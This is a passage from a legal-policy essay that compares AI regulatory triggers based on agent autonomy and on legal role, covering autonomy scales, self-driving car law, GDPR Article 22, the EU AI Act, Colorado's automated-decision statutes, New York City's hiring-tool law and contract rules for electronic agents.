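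Zheng and colleagues avoid the problem by giving each agent two separate ratings. One rates what it can do, from C1 for simple pattern recognition to C5 for running an entire operation. The other rates what the company allows it to do:

- A1: the agent performs a single task when a person calls on it.
- A2: it gives advice.
- A3: it acts under supervision, and people can reverse or limit the effects.
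- A4: it pursues a goal within fixed limits, with nobody approving each step.
- A5: it runs under general policies that people set beforehand.

A system's capability limits how much autonomy it may have, so a system at capability level C1 may go no higher than autonomy level A1. Within that limit, the company chooses a level based on the risk, whether the actions can be reversed and who will be accountable, so even a very capable agent may have very little autonomy.

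The benefit formula badly breaks this rule because it has the lowest ability yet acts without supervision. That mismatch explains its danger better than either rating alone. A weakness of the framework as a model for legislation is that Zheng and colleagues tie permission to the accountability that the organisation is prepared to accept. An oil company has good reason to be careful with its own refinery, but a lender may be less careful when its errors harm other people.

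A public rule would need someone outside the firm to check a system's level of autonomy. Feng and colleagues propose "autonomy certificates", which a government agency or another third party would issue. The developer would submit the agent with evidence that it never exceeds a certain level, and the certifier would run its own tests. A new tool or working environment would invalidate the certificate. This condition is sensible, but it shows how much less stable autonomy is than training compute, which is fixed once the training run ends. A deployer may be able to switch off human approval in a settings menu.

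The proposed test could also assign the same level to an agent that needs help because it is incompetent and one that needs help because its designer made it stop and ask. The certifier would first run the agent without help, then gradually add human involvement until the agent completed its tasks reliably. The smallest sufficient amount of help would determine its level. To tell the two kinds of agent apart, the certifier would have to examine the records of each run.

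### Self-driving cars and the driver's responsibility

Engineers and lawyers have worked harder on an autonomy threshold for driving than for any other field. The Society of Automotive Engineers (SAE) publishes a six-level scale, and many scales for AI agents are modeled on it.

| SAE level | What the system does | What the person does |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | Gives warnings or momentary help | Drives |
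| 1 | Steers or controls speed | Does the rest of the driving |
| 2 | Steers and controls speed | Watches the road and corrects the system |
| 3 | Drives in certain conditions | Takes over when the system asks |
| 4 | Drives in certain conditions and handles its own failures | Need not take over in those conditions |
| 5 | Drives wherever a person could | Need not drive |

The important boundary for responsibility is between SAE levels 2 and 3, because at level 3 the person may stop watching the road. The SAE scale is an engineering standard and doesn't determine who commits an offence. Great Britain's *Automated Vehicles Act 2024* attaches legal consequences to a similar boundary. Under section 1, a vehicle travels "autonomously" if its equipment controls it and no individual is monitoring the vehicle or its surroundings in order to intervene immediately.

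To pass the Act's self-driving test, a vehicle must be designed to travel autonomously and be capable of doing so "safely and legally". A car fails if its maker designed it for constant supervision, however well it drives, or if it is unsafe, even if its maker wants to leave it unsupervised. Officials assess safety and legality for particular places and circumstances, so a car might pass on motorways and fail in city streets. The Secretary of State can authorise a vehicle that passes. Like Zheng and colleagues, Parliament made ability a condition of permission.

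Authorisation changes the legal position of the person in the driving seat, whom the Act calls the "user-in-charge" while the self-driving feature is on. Under section 47, this person commits no offence arising from the way the car drives. If the car breaks the speed limit on a motorway while they look out of the window, for example, they are not guilty of speeding. A company or other body, the "authorised self-driving entity", has general responsibility for ensuring that the car continues to meet the standard of the self-driving test, and must be of good repute and financially sound.

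Section 48 of the Act limits the person's immunity. If the car demands that the person take over, the immunity generally ends when the allotted time runs out, even if the person has not taken over. It still covers an offence that results from the car failing to deal safely with the unanswered demand. The person remains responsible for unpaid tolls, and loses the immunity if they tamper with the equipment so that the car drives itself where it is not authorised to. Anyone who relies on the immunity in court must prove that they were the user-in-charge at the time.

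None of this protects drivers yet. The Secretary of State cannot authorise any vehicle until Parliament has approved a statement of safety principles. The junior minister Lightwood (2026), in *New consultation on draft statutory statement of safety principles for automated vehicles*, said that the government would lay the statement before Parliament in 2027. The law firm CMS, in *UK Government consults on safety principles for automated vehicles*, expects full implementation in the second half of that year. The Act's rules on permits for automated passenger services took effect earlier, on 15 May 2026, according to Digital Policy Alert's *Automated Vehicles Act 2024 (Commencement No. 2) Regulations 2026 enter into force*.

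### Decisions based "solely" on automated processing

Data protection law uses autonomy as a test for some decisions about people. Article 22 of the EU's General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) gives people a right not to be subject to a decision "based solely on automated processing" if it has legal effects for them or affects them in a similarly significant way. The test therefore combines autonomy with legal role. It doesn't cover a program that sorts holiday photographs without supervision, which has no such effect, or a loan decision that a bank employee really makes.

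The article allows exceptions for decisions that are necessary for a contract, authorised by law, or based on the person's explicit consent. An organisation that relies on a contract or consent must at least let the person obtain human intervention, give their view and contest the decision.

Companies could use the word "solely" to avoid the rule. A bank could have a clerk sign every refusal its software produced and claim that a human had decided. Or one company could calculate a score and another act on it, so that each could deny having made an automated decision. The EU's Court of Justice ruled on the second arrangement in December 2023, in a case about SCHUFA, Germany's main credit-rating agency. A woman who had been refused a loan asked SCHUFA how it had calculated her score. SCHUFA replied that it only supplied the score and that the lender made the decision.

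The court held that calculating the score was itself an automated decision if the lender "draws strongly" on it. The German court that referred the case had found that a poor score almost always led to a refusal. If only the lender's refusal counted as the decision, SCHUFA wouldn't have to explain the score, and the lender usually couldn't. The judgment makes the rule depend less on who signed the refusal and more on what determined it. That makes the rule harder to avoid, but it also makes it less certain when the rule applies, since a company that sells scores may not know how heavily each customer relies on them.

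Legislators have since loosened the rule in Britain and may do so in the EU. The UK's Data (Use and Access) Act 2025 replaces Article 22 in British law and treats a decision as solely automated if there is "no meaningful human involvement" in it. It keeps a general restriction on decisions that use sensitive data, such as health records. For most others, it allows automation as long as the organisation informs people and lets them contest the result. In November 2025 the European Commission proposed rewriting the EU's Article 22 to make clear that a company may automate a decision necessary for a contract even if a human could have made it. Under both texts, autonomy still triggers safeguards but is a weaker reason to forbid a decision.

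### Weapons, high-risk systems and agents

American military policy uses autonomy to decide how much review a weapon needs. Under Directive 3000.09, which the US Defense Department reissued in January 2023, a weapon is autonomous if, once activated, it can select and attack targets without further action by an operator. A weapon that attacks only targets an operator has selected is semi-autonomous. An autonomous weapon still counts as autonomous if an operator can override it, so being able to interrupt an attack does not count as approving it.

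US Department of Defense Directive 3000.09 requires senior officials to review most autonomous weapons before formal development and again before the armed forces field them. The exemptions include some supervised systems that defend bases and ships against sudden missile attack, where people could die if the system had to wait for approval. Weapons must be designed to let commanders and operators exercise "appropriate levels of human judgment over the use of force", and officials decide what is appropriate for each weapon. The directive does not require a person to approve each strike, although people often assume that it does.

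Article 3(1) of the EU AI Act includes autonomy in its definition of an AI system, but requires so little of it that nearly all AI qualifies. Article 14 requires human oversight of high-risk systems in proportion to their risks, level of autonomy and context of use. Autonomy therefore affects how much oversight a high-risk system needs, but other factors, usually the system's use, determine whether it counts as high-risk. For systems that identify people remotely by their faces or other bodily features, Article 14 generally requires two people to confirm a match before anyone acts on it.

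Singapore published a voluntary framework for agentic AI in January 2026. It advises organisations to limit an agent's autonomy and its access to tools and data, and to set checkpoints where a person must approve the agent's actions. These measures allow finer control than a single autonomy level for the whole agent, because the same agent can read documents freely and still need approval to send money.

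China issued its own opinions on intelligent agents in 2026. Larry Catá Backer, a law professor at Pennsylvania State University, compares them with Singapore's framework and other instruments in a paper whose abstract appears in Legal Theory Blog's *Backer on China's Regulation of Agentic AI in Comparative Perspective* (2026). Backer finds that governments increasingly share a vocabulary of autonomy, oversight and accountability but use it for different ends. In Backer's reading, Singapore's framework serves market integrity, while China's opinions serve socialist modernisation coordinated by the party and the state. Two countries could therefore agree on which agents are autonomous but impose different duties on the people who run them.

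### Whether autonomy should change who is responsible

Critics of the autonomy trigger worry that if the law treats a system's independence as important, a company may argue that the system, not the company, caused the harm. California's AB 316, in effect since January 2026, bars this defense for anyone who developed, modified or used the AI system. A defendant may still dispute causation, argue that it could not have foreseen the harm, or point to the fault of others.

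Data protection authorities have taken a similar view. Reed and colleagues describe how the Dutch tax authority used an automated scoring system that marked thousands of benefit applicants from certain minorities as suspected fraudsters. The authority argued that no human had personally decided to discriminate. The Dutch regulator rejected this argument because an organisation that deploys a decision-making system and uses its output is responsible for the result. Chan and colleagues also hold that calling a system agentic does not shift responsibility away from people. They compare the people behind a system to an employer, who can be liable for negligent hiring when an employee causes harm.

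The British rule on self-driving cars is consistent with this. It relieves the person in the driving seat because the car is driving itself, but Parliament transferred responsibility for the driving to another legal person, with money and a reputation to lose. AB 316 blocks the defence that the machine alone is to blame, and leaves courts free to decide which of the people behind it should pay. Autonomy can justify moving responsibility from one person to another, but that doesn't mean nobody should be responsible.

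Autonomy can also affect how much care the responsible person must take. Reed and colleagues note that legal responsibility for human agents and for machines depends on what someone could foresee and what precautions they took. Even rules that demand a result, such as those of the GDPR, in practice require something like "due diligence" once regulators issue guidance and treat firms that follow it more leniently. This is a problem when an agent is unpredictable, because a firm might admit that it is responsible for the agent and still escape liability if nobody could have predicted the agent's particular action.

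Supporters of an autonomy trigger can reply that a firm can prepare for an agent's mistakes without predicting exactly what they will be. The firm knows that an agent acting without approval will sometimes do something unexpected, so it can cap what the agent may spend, limit which accounts it can reach and make its actions reversible where possible. The less a person checks beforehand, the more of these precautions the law can reasonably require. *Characterizing AI Agents for Alignment and Governance* supports using levels of autonomy this way, and warns that identical standards for very different agents would create either needless barriers or dangerous gaps in oversight.

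Reed and colleagues point out that firms have a reason not to monitor their agents closely. Close monitoring produces evidence that a firm knew about a problem, while a firm that barely looks can plausibly claim ignorance. If responsibility depends on knowledge, the careful firm may end up worse off. A duty to keep records whenever an agent acts without approval would remove the careless firm's advantage, because failing to keep records would itself break the rule.

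## The case for legal role: systems that decide about people

A landlord turns down a tenant because a spreadsheet formula divided her income by the rent and produced too small a number. Across the street, another landlord turns down a tenant because a leading language model read his bank statements and advised against him. If both refusals rest on mistakes, both people lose a home, and the second gains nothing from the sophistication of the system that got him wrong. People who favour a legal-role trigger argue from pairs like this:

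1. Most of the recorded harm that software does to individuals comes from decisions about them.
2. The size of that harm depends on what the decision concerns, not on how clever the system is.
3. The law already gives duties to those who make such decisions, including duties to give reasons, hear appeals and not discriminate.
4. So an AI rule should attach to the decision, whatever technology produced it.

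The claim about recorded harm is the weakest. Some of the best-documented scandals involved decisions, such as the Dutch benefit-fraud scores and Australia's automated debt recovery, but such harms are more likely to be recorded. Someone whom an agency wrongly accuses gets a letter, can sue and may eventually get a public inquiry, whereas someone who loses money to a scammer using a language model may never learn that AI played a part. Other harms to individuals, such as fake nude pictures, involve no decision at all. The argument still works if "much" replaces "most", but it then supports rules on decisions only as one part of AI law.

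The claim about size holds up better. A rough estimate of the damage from wrong decisions is

H = N × e × L

where N is the number of decisions, e the share that are wrong and L the loss from each wrong one. Suppose a program screens 20,000 applications for flats, wrongly refuses 2% of them, and each refusal costs the applicant $3,000. The loss is $1.2 million. A better model that errs only 0.5% of the time cuts it to $300,000. A music service that makes 20,000 recommendations with the same 2% error rate, at five cents of annoyance each, does $20 of damage. Changing the model reduced the loss fourfold, while changing the subject of the decision reduced it 60,000-fold. Ability still matters, but a regulator who can learn only one fact about a system would do well to ask what it decides.

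A rule triggered by legal role takes little account of how many decisions a system affects. A landlord with four flats and a screening company that serves half the landlords in a city make the same kind of decision, but the company's mistake can lead many landlords to refuse the same applicant.

Rules based on legal role have practical appeal because they build on existing duties. American lenders must already give reasons when they refuse credit, and an employer may not discriminate by race whether a manager or a program picks the candidates. A rule attached to the decision can use the same regulators and decades of case law. A new rule can still add to these duties, because a rejected applicant who doesn't know that a program scored her can't challenge the score. Supporters of Colorado's 2026 law say in Colorado Senate Democrats' *Senate Approves Legislation to Establish Colorado’s Regulatory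 Framework on Automated Decision-Making Technology* that people harmed by automated decisions "deserve to know what criteria went into that decision" and to have a chance to correct mistakes.

### Europe's list of high-risk uses

The EU AI Act relies on legal role more than on anything else for its rules on high-risk systems. Under Article 6(2), a system is high-risk if its intended purpose appears in Annex III, which covers eight areas:

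- biometrics
- critical infrastructure
- education
- employment
- essential services, public and private
- law enforcement
- migration and border control
- courts and elections

The annex lists particular uses within each area. In employment, for example, it lists software that filters applications, evaluates candidates or helps decide on promotion and dismissal. In essential services, it lists software that assesses eligibility for public benefits or rates a person's creditworthiness, but not software that detects financial fraud. A few entries, such as safety components in the water supply, do not involve decisions about people.

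A list gives firms more certainty than a general standard would, but it misses whatever its drafters left off. A recital in the European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), which amended the Act in July, explains that bias can also arise outside high-risk systems. It mentions tools that score applications for public permits or licences, which may effectively shut some groups out of public services. The amendment lets the firms and agencies behind such tools process sensitive data, such as ethnicity, to look for bias, but it doesn't require them to look for it.

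Annex III would also cover a great deal of harmless software if it stood alone. Article 6(3) therefore exempts a listed system that poses no significant risk of harm, including by not "materially influencing the outcome of decision making". The system must meet at least one of four conditions:

- It performs a narrow procedural task, such as sorting incoming documents into categories.
- It improves something a person has already finished, such as the wording of a letter.
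- It looks for patterns in earlier decisions, for instance to show that a teacher has marked one pupil unusually harshly, and does not replace the original judgement without proper human review.
- It does preparatory work for an assessment, such as translating a document.

These conditions would exempt many firms without the article's further rule that a listed system always counts as high-risk if it profiles people. Profiling means using personal data to evaluate things like people's performance at work, finances, health or behaviour. A program that ranks applicants by how well they are likely to do the job is profiling them, so its developer can't claim the exemption by calling the ranking preparatory. A program that files applications by department can use the exemption. For decisions about people, the limit on profiling prevents more avoidance than the general test of influence, because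 it depends on what the program does with the data rather than how much attention a manager pays to the result.

The developer initially decides whether an exemption applies. It must write down its assessment before the system goes on the market, show it to authorities on request and register the system in an EU database. The 2026 amendment shortened the registration form but still requires registration, so journalists and regulators can see which firms have exempted themselves.

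Article 6(1) provides a second route into the high-risk category, for AI in regulated products such as lifts and medical devices. A system qualifies if the product must undergo a third-party safety assessment and the system is either the product itself or its "safety component". The amendment narrowed the definition of "safety component". A component now performs a safety function only if its developer intends it to prevent or reduce risks to health, safety or property. AI that serves only convenience, efficiency or similar aims unrelated to safety no longer qualifies.

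Under this rule, software that keeps lift doors from closing on a hand would count as a safety component, while software that predicts when people will call the lift, so as to shorten the wait, would not. But the European Union also provided that a system counts, whatever its purpose, if its failure would endanger health and safety. The waiting-time software would therefore be a safety component if a fault in it could make the lift move with its doors open. This means the rule narrows the category less than the list of exclusions suggests.

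None of these duties applies yet. The amendment postponed them from August 2026 to 2 December 2027 for the uses in Annex III, and from August 2027 to 2 August 2028 for AI in regulated products, because technical standards and national authorities were not ready. It also confirmed that a company that lawfully sells even one unit of a system before the relevant date can generally go on selling the same type without new duties, as long as the design doesn't change significantly. A firm that sells hiring software to private employers therefore has a reason to launch just before December 2027 and avoid significant design changes afterwards.

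### Principal basis and intended use in American rules

The US government uses a legal-role trigger for its own AI systems. In April 2025, the White House's Office of Management and Budget issued Memorandum M-25-21, which tells federal agencies to treat AI as "high-impact" when its output is a principal basis for decisions or actions with a legal, material, binding or significant effect on people's rights, safety or access to things like housing, credit and public services. Agencies must test such systems before use, assess their impact, monitor them and give affected people a way to appeal.

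The memorandum replaced one from the Biden administration, M-24-10, that also used the phrase "principal basis". The two administrations disagreed about training compute but chose nearly the same trigger for government decisions. Under the memorandum, AI can be high-impact whether or not a person oversees the decision, so an agency can't avoid the rules just by adding human oversight. It can still argue that the output was only one consideration among several, although "a principal basis" allows for more than one. Certain uses, including some that decide on benefits, are presumed to be high-impact, and an agency that disagrees must give its reasons in writing.

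The US Food and Drug Administration regulates software as a medical device if its maker intends it to diagnose, treat or prevent disease. Officials infer that intention from labels, advertising, design and other evidence, but under a 2021 rule, a maker's knowledge of how doctors use a product doesn't prove intention by itself. The same language model could therefore be unregulated as a general writing assistant but regulated as a medical device when another company sells it for reading scans.

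Since 2016, US medical device rules have excluded some software that advises health professionals. Among other conditions, the software must let professionals independently review the basis for each recommendation, so that they needn't rely mainly on the program. Software that gives the same advice to patients doesn't qualify, because patients are less able to check it. The 2022 version of the FDA's guidance *Clinical Decision Support Software* generally treated software as a device if it gave a single recommendation instead of a set of options. Under the January 2026 revision, the FDA does not intend to enforce the device rules against such software if only one option is clinically appropriate and the software meets the other conditions. This spares doctors from reading through inappropriate options, but it leaves the maker to judge, at least at first, whether a second reasonable option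 exists.

### Colorado's two laws

Colorado has changed what triggers its AI law more openly than any other jurisdiction. In 2024 it passed Senate Bill 24-205, which Byte Back (2026), a privacy law blog, describes as the first comprehensive state AI law. The Act regulated "high-risk" AI systems, which it defined by their role in decisions rather than by their technology. A system was high-risk if it made a consequential decision or was a "substantial factor" in making one. An AI output was a substantial factor if it assisted in making the decision and could alter the outcome. Developers and deployers of high-risk systems had to use reasonable care to protect people from algorithmic discrimination.

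Governor Jared Polis signed the Act with stated reservations and soon formed a working group to revise it, while the legislature delayed the Act's start date to June 2026. In April 2026 xAI, Elon Musk's AI company, sued to block it. According to *Colorado Legislature Again Amends Landmark AI Law* (2026), by the privacy advocacy group EPIC, xAI claims that parts of the Act violate constitutional guarantees of free speech and equal protection, and the US Justice Department moved to intervene. EPIC also says the Act had become a prime target in the Trump administration's campaign against state AI laws. On 14 May Polis signed a replacement, so the 2024 Act never took effect.

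The replacement, the Colorado General Assembly's *Senate Bill 26-189*, applies to decisions made from 1 January 2027. It covers "automated decision-making technology" when someone uses it to "materially influence" a consequential decision about education, employment, housing, finance, insurance, health care, or essential government services and benefits. The old Act's coverage also depended on consequential decisions, so PYMNTS's *Colorado Refines, Rather Than Retreats From, AI Regulation* (2026) is only half right to describe the change as a shift from the technology to its real-world outcomes. The trigger changed in two more specific ways, which have opposite effects.

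Colorado's new Act covers more technology than the old one, which applied only to AI systems. It applies to any technology that processes personal data and uses computation to produce output that helps to "make, guide, or assist" a decision about someone. A simple formula can qualify, although it falls outside the EU's definition of AI. The Act excludes calculators, and spreadsheets that need human analysis and use no machine learning. A landlord who reads a number off a spreadsheet and then decides for himself is therefore probably outside the Act, while a company whose program applies the same formula and sends out the refusals is probably covered.

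At the same time, the new Act narrowed the trigger by requiring an output to have more influence. The output must actually affect the outcome and be more than a "de minimis" factor (one too small to matter), whereas under the old Act it only had to be capable of altering the outcome.

The new statute cut the duties much more than it narrowed the trigger. Davis Wright Tremaine's *Colorado AI Act Repealed and Replaced by Narrower Statute* (2026), a law firm's comparison of the two statutes, lists risk management, impact assessments and the duty of care among the obligations that disappeared. Deployers also no longer have to report to the Attorney General. They must tell people beforehand that they use the technology, which they can do with a prominent public notice, and if the decision goes against someone, they must explain the program's role within 30 days. That person can correct wrong personal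 data and ask for a human to reconsider the decision, but only "to the extent commercially reasonable". The right of correction covers facts and not scores, so a tenant can fix a wrong income figure but can't demand a better rating.

Developers must give deployers documentation on intended uses, training data and known limitations. This duty partly addresses the complaint that rules based on legal role take effect too late, because it can apply as soon as a developer markets a product for decisions about people, before anyone uses it to assess an applicant.

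Discrimination remains unlawful even though Colorado dropped the duty of care. A rejected applicant can still sue under the state's existing anti-discrimination laws, and leaving the decision to software gives a company no defence. Courts are to divide fault between developer and deployer according to how much each contributed to the violation, and a contract that shifts one party's own liability for such discrimination to the other is generally void. But only the Attorney General can enforce the new notices and rights, and a first-time offender will often get 60 days to fix the violation before facing a penalty.

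EPIC objects to this, and to exemptions for many of the industries most likely to automate important decisions. Most of the Act does not apply to health-care organisations covered by the federal privacy law HIPAA, except when they act as employers. The Act treats insurers as compliant if they follow a separate Colorado statute on algorithms. It also excludes activities related to fraud-prevention technology, which may exempt a program that scores benefit claimants as suspected fraudsters. With this exclusion, whether the Act applies depends on why an organisation makes a decision as well as on what happens to the person.

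Business groups think the Act is still too broad. In *Comments on the Interim Draft Rules Implementing the Automated Decision-Making Technology Act*, Crenshaw (2026) asks Colorado, on behalf of the US Chamber of Commerce, to confirm that tools applying fixed criteria set by people, such as an eligibility threshold, are not covered, since they exercise no discretion. This argument has some merit, because a landlord who publishes a minimum income can explain a refusal in one sentence. But a programmer can mistype the minimum, or a database can hold the wrong income, and the applicant then needs the notice and the right of correction as much as if a neural network had refused her.

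xAI's lawsuit may also delay enforcement. As Davis Wright Tremaine reported in May, a federal court ordered the Attorney General not to enforce the 2024 Act, or any replacement passed in that session, for violations up to 14 days after it rules on xAI's planned motion for an injunction. The new law removed many of the provisions that xAI attacked, and EPIC thinks that some or all of the claims may now be moot.

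### How much influence is enough

"Materially influence" is the most contested phrase in the new law, and the legislature left the Attorney General to clarify it. In August the Colorado Attorney General's *Notice of Proposed Rulemaking* (2026) proposed two standards. Standard 1 treats an output as de minimis only if its effect on the outcome is "trifling, trivial, or incidental". Standard 2 treats an output as de minimis if it is not a "substantial factor", which can be the case when other, independent information played a significantly larger role. The 2024 Act also used the term "substantial factor", but an output that could have altered the outcome met that test under the Act and may not meet it under Standard 2.

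A rejected applicant can't know what influenced a manager's decision. Both standards therefore presume that an output, such as a score, ranking or recommendation, influenced the decision if it concerned the applicant, agreed with the result, and either was reviewed by the decision-maker beforehand or determined what the decision-maker saw. The deployer must then prove that it had no influence.

Suppose a manager sees that a program has given an applicant a low score, reads her file and rejects her. Under Standard 1, the employer can rebut the presumption by showing that the manager recorded an opinion before seeing the score, which helps establish whether the score changed the manager's mind. Under Standard 2, the employer can rebut it by showing that the manager reviewed substantial other information that supported the result, understood the subject and had the authority to decide. These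 conditions show only that the manager could have decided independently, so a manager who saw the low score first and then searched the file for reasons to agree with it could meet them all.

Even Standard 2 works well against the common practice of using software to screen out applicants before a recruiter sees them. If a program receives 1,000 applications and shows a recruiter only the 50 it ranks highest, the employer can't truthfully claim that anyone reviewed substantial information about the other 950 applicants.

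According to Crenshaw, the interim draft of 6 October adopted Standard 2. The Chamber supports that choice but wants the Attorney General to delete the presumption's condition that the output agree with the result, arguing that correlation does not prove causation. The Chamber is right about that. If a careful manager would have agreed with the program on 900 of 1,000 rejections anyway, the presumption covers all 900, although the program changed none of them. But the employer holds all the evidence about how its managers decide, and can easily collect better evidence by having some of them decide before they see the score. If there were no presumption, the applicant or the state would have to prove what the manager would have done without the program.

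*A view from DC* (Zweifel-Keegan, 2026), written for the International Association of Privacy Professionals, compares Colorado's rules with California's, which also take effect on 1 January 2027. California's rules cover only technology that substantially replaces human decision-making, meaning that a business uses the output without human involvement. A person counts as involved if they know how to interpret the output, analyse it along with any other relevant information, and have the authority to change the decision. CCIA (2026), a technology industry association, cites California's higher threshold in asking Colorado to raise its own.

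Colorado's Standard 2 already moves in that direction. Its evidence for rebuttal (independent analysis, subject knowledge and authority) closely resembles California's test for human involvement. A law based on a decision's effect on a person thus comes to depend on how closely another person supervised the decision, which is a question about autonomy. It then has the main problem of autonomy-based rules, which is that it can reward firms for adding a reviewer whether or not the reviewer improves the decisions.

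Consumer groups have the opposite worry, that deployers could use parts of the draft rules to evade responsibility. EPIC, the Consumer Federation of America and the children's advocacy group Fairplay raised this in joint comments in October. The Attorney General must adopt final rules on notices and consumer rights by 1 January 2027, but may choose whether to define "materially influence".

### Whether firms can define themselves out

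New York City provides the best evidence on how such words work in practice. Its Local Law 144, which the city began to enforce in July 2023, requires employers that use an automated employment decision tool to commission a yearly bias audit, publish a summary and notify candidates. The law covers tools that "substantially assist or replace" discretionary decisions. The city's rules define this phrase narrowly, so a tool is covered only if the employer relies on its output alone, gives it more weight than any other criterion, or uses it to overrule conclusions reached in another way.

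A score can decide who gets a job without meeting any of these conditions. Suppose an interview counts for 60% and a program's score for 40%:

| Candidate | Interview | Program's score | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ana | 70 | 50 | 62 |
| Ben | 65 | 90 | 75 |

Ana did better in the interview, but Ben gets the job because of the program's mark. Since the interview has more weight, the employer can skip the audit by saying that the program doesn't substantially assist the decision. If a trained manager reviews both marks and is free to choose Ana, the other laws give different answers.

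| Rule | What brings the program under it | Does it cover Ana's rejection? |
|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act | Its purpose is to evaluate candidates, and it profiles them | Yes, once the duties apply |
| Colorado's 2024 Act | It assists the decision and could alter the outcome | Yes, had the Act taken effect |
| Colorado's 2026 Act, Standard 1 | It affects the outcome more than trivially | Yes |
| Colorado's 2026 Act, Standard 2 | It is a substantial factor | Probably, because the interview favoured Ana |
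| California's rules | It decides without qualified human involvement | No |
| New York City's law | It outweighs every other criterion, or overrules them | Probably not |

Wright and colleagues (2024), in *Null Compliance*, tested how New York's law worked by having 155 student investigators search the websites of 391 employers for the documents it requires. The students found 18 audit reports, from under 5% of the employers, and 13 notices to candidates. The rest didn't necessarily break the law, because some may not use such tools and others may have concluded that theirs fell outside the definition. Outsiders can't tell whether an employer that posts nothing is exempt or in breach, which is the problem the paper's title refers to.

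The New York State Comptroller, who audits public bodies, found in December 2025 that the city had done little to tell them apart either. The city's consumer protection department had received only two complaints about such tools in two years, which is unsurprising because candidates rarely know that an employer has used one. The department had reviewed 32 companies and found one case of non-compliance, while the Comptroller's auditors found at least 17 potential cases at the same companies. Some of New York's failure is therefore due to poor enforcement rather than the trigger, although a definition that depends on private weightings makes an inspector's job much harder.

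Europe's list of high-risk uses has also been hard to apply. In 2023 appliedAI, a German organisation that helps companies adopt AI, tried to classify 106 AI systems used in business under the draft AI Act. It judged 18% to be high-risk and 42% not, and could not classify the other 40%. The exercise predates the final wording of Article 6(3), so it can't show how many systems remain unclear today, but it does show that listing uses doesn't remove doubt about which systems are high-risk. For example, someone still has to decide whether "employment" covers a program that schedules shifts.

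Firms can also exclude themselves by how they describe a product. Colorado excludes a chatbot that gives consumers information or recommendations if nobody markets, configures or intends it for consequential decisions and an acceptable use policy forbids that use. A paragraph in the terms of service may therefore protect the developer. An employer that uses the chatbot to rank applicants anyway has probably lost the exclusion, because someone now intends it for that purpose. Under the EU's AI Act, the employer would take on a provider's duties by changing the system's purpose, and the original developer would not have to hand over documentation if it had clearly ruled out high-risk uses. Responsibility then falls on the party that chose the use, which seems fair, but that party may know nothing about how the model was trained.

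Language models also blur the line between organising information and judging it. Colorado and the EU can both exempt tools that only prepare material for a person. But a program that condenses a ten-page application into 100 words has to choose what to leave out, and a summary that describes someone as "inexperienced" can have the same effect as a low score. Colorado's proposed rules partly address this by treating any opinion, characterisation or non-objective conclusion as an inference, which can bring the tool under the Act. They do less about an accurate summary that omits the applicant's best job.

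The EU took a firmer approach when it banned AI systems that make fake intimate images of real people without their consent. A developer can break the ban if its system is meant to make such images, or if the system's design or capabilities make them a foreseeable and reproducible outcome and the system lacks adequate safeguards. A disclaimer alone is not a defence. Drafters could take the same approach to systems that decide about people, and cover any developer that can foresee employers ranking applicants with its product, even if its terms of service forbid it. But this would cover too many developers, because employers could rank applicants with almost any general-purpose chatbot.

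For the lightest duties, a legislature could drop the test of influence and require a notice whenever a program has scored or ranked someone for a job, a home or a loan. Employers would send some notices about scores that changed nothing, but a notice costs little, and employers would have much less to argue about if the rule didn't depend on what the manager was thinking. The legislature could then reserve the test for expensive duties such as audits, where needless coverage does more harm.

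## The case for legal role: systems that make contracts or act for a client

Software also takes on a legal role when it buys, sells or gives advice on someone's behalf. Contract law settles who must pay when a program makes a deal that nobody read, and it lets the other party rely on what the program appears to agree to. Fiduciary law requires people such as investment advisers and lawyers to put a client's interests before their own, which protects the client from the people who run the program.

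Both bodies of law are much older than AI, and neither requires anyone to measure a model's abilities. They also make it hard to escape a duty by replacing an employee with a program. Ian Ayres and Jack Balkin, in *The Law of AI is the Law of Risky Agents Without Intentions* (2024), argue that nobody should get a lower standard of care by using an AI agent instead of a human one. Because a program has no intentions for a court to examine, they would have courts judge the people behind it by objective standards, such as reasonable care.

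### How a program makes a binding contract

A contract needs at least two parties, and a program can't be a party because it isn't a person. Courts have already solved this problem for simple machines. In *Thornton v Shoe Lane Parking*, a 1971 English case about a car park, Lord Denning reasoned that the owner of a ticket machine makes an offer by presenting it as ready to take money. The customer accepts by paying, and the owner needn't know that the customer exists.

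American law applies the same idea to software. The National Conference of Commissioners on Uniform State Laws' *Uniform Electronic Transactions Act* (1999), or UETA, is a model text that every state except New York has adopted, according to Proskauer's *Contract Law in the Age of Agentic AI*. It uses the term "electronic agent" for a program that acts without a person's review, but the drafters' comments call such a program a tool, so it is not a legal agent. Section 14 has three rules:

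- Two electronic agents can form a contract even if no individual knew what they did or what terms they agreed.
- An electronic agent and a person can form a contract, for instance when the person clicks a button that they have reason to know will complete the purchase.
- Ordinary contract law determines the terms.

The Massachusetts Legislature's *Section 14* keeps the wording on contracts between two programs unchanged. The drafters addressed the worry that a machine intends nothing by saying that the necessary intention comes from the people who program and use it. In 1999 they assumed that programs would stay within preset instructions, but they foresaw that AI might one day act "autonomously, and not just automatically", and expected courts to adapt the definition.

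The Uniform Electronic Transactions Act uses autonomy in its definition of an electronic agent, so a program doesn't qualify if a clerk reviews each of its orders. But the lack of review creates no extra duty of care. It only prevents the user from denying the contract on the ground that no human saw it.

The United Nations Commission on International Trade Law (UNCITRAL) adopted its Model Law on Automated Contracting in July 2024. It takes effect only where a legislature enacts it, and Slaw's *Commonwealth Model Law on Digital Trade* describes a newer text meant to help Commonwealth countries enact it. Under article 5, nobody can challenge a contract solely because no person reviewed the system's actions. Article 7 attributes those actions by whatever procedure the parties agreed on. If they agreed on none, it attributes the actions to the person who uses the system to carry them out, and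 an unexpected result alone does not change the attribution.

UNCITRAL's (2025) guide to the Model Law lists facts that help identify the user, including who deployed the system, who controlled its settings and who benefited. A user who rents the system from a company that runs it answers to the seller, and may have a separate claim against the company. According to the guide, Article 7 determines to whom an action is attributed, while other law determines that person's liability.

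Article 8, which countries may leave out, deals with unexpected actions. It stops the other party from relying on an action if two conditions are met:

- The party behind the system could not reasonably have expected the action.
- The other party knew, or should have known, that the first party didn't expect it.

The parties can agree on a different rule. According to UNCITRAL, the drafters made article 8 optional because existing law could deal with unexpected actions, and a special rule might interfere with that law.

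### An agent orders 1,000 chairs instead of 10

Suppose a hotel tells its AI purchasing agent to buy 10 chairs at $80 each. The agent orders 1,000, and the seller's program accepts. The hotel expected to spend $800 and now faces a bill for $80,000. If the order stands, the hotel must take the chairs or compensate the seller. Compensation may cost less than the chairs if the seller can find another buyer.

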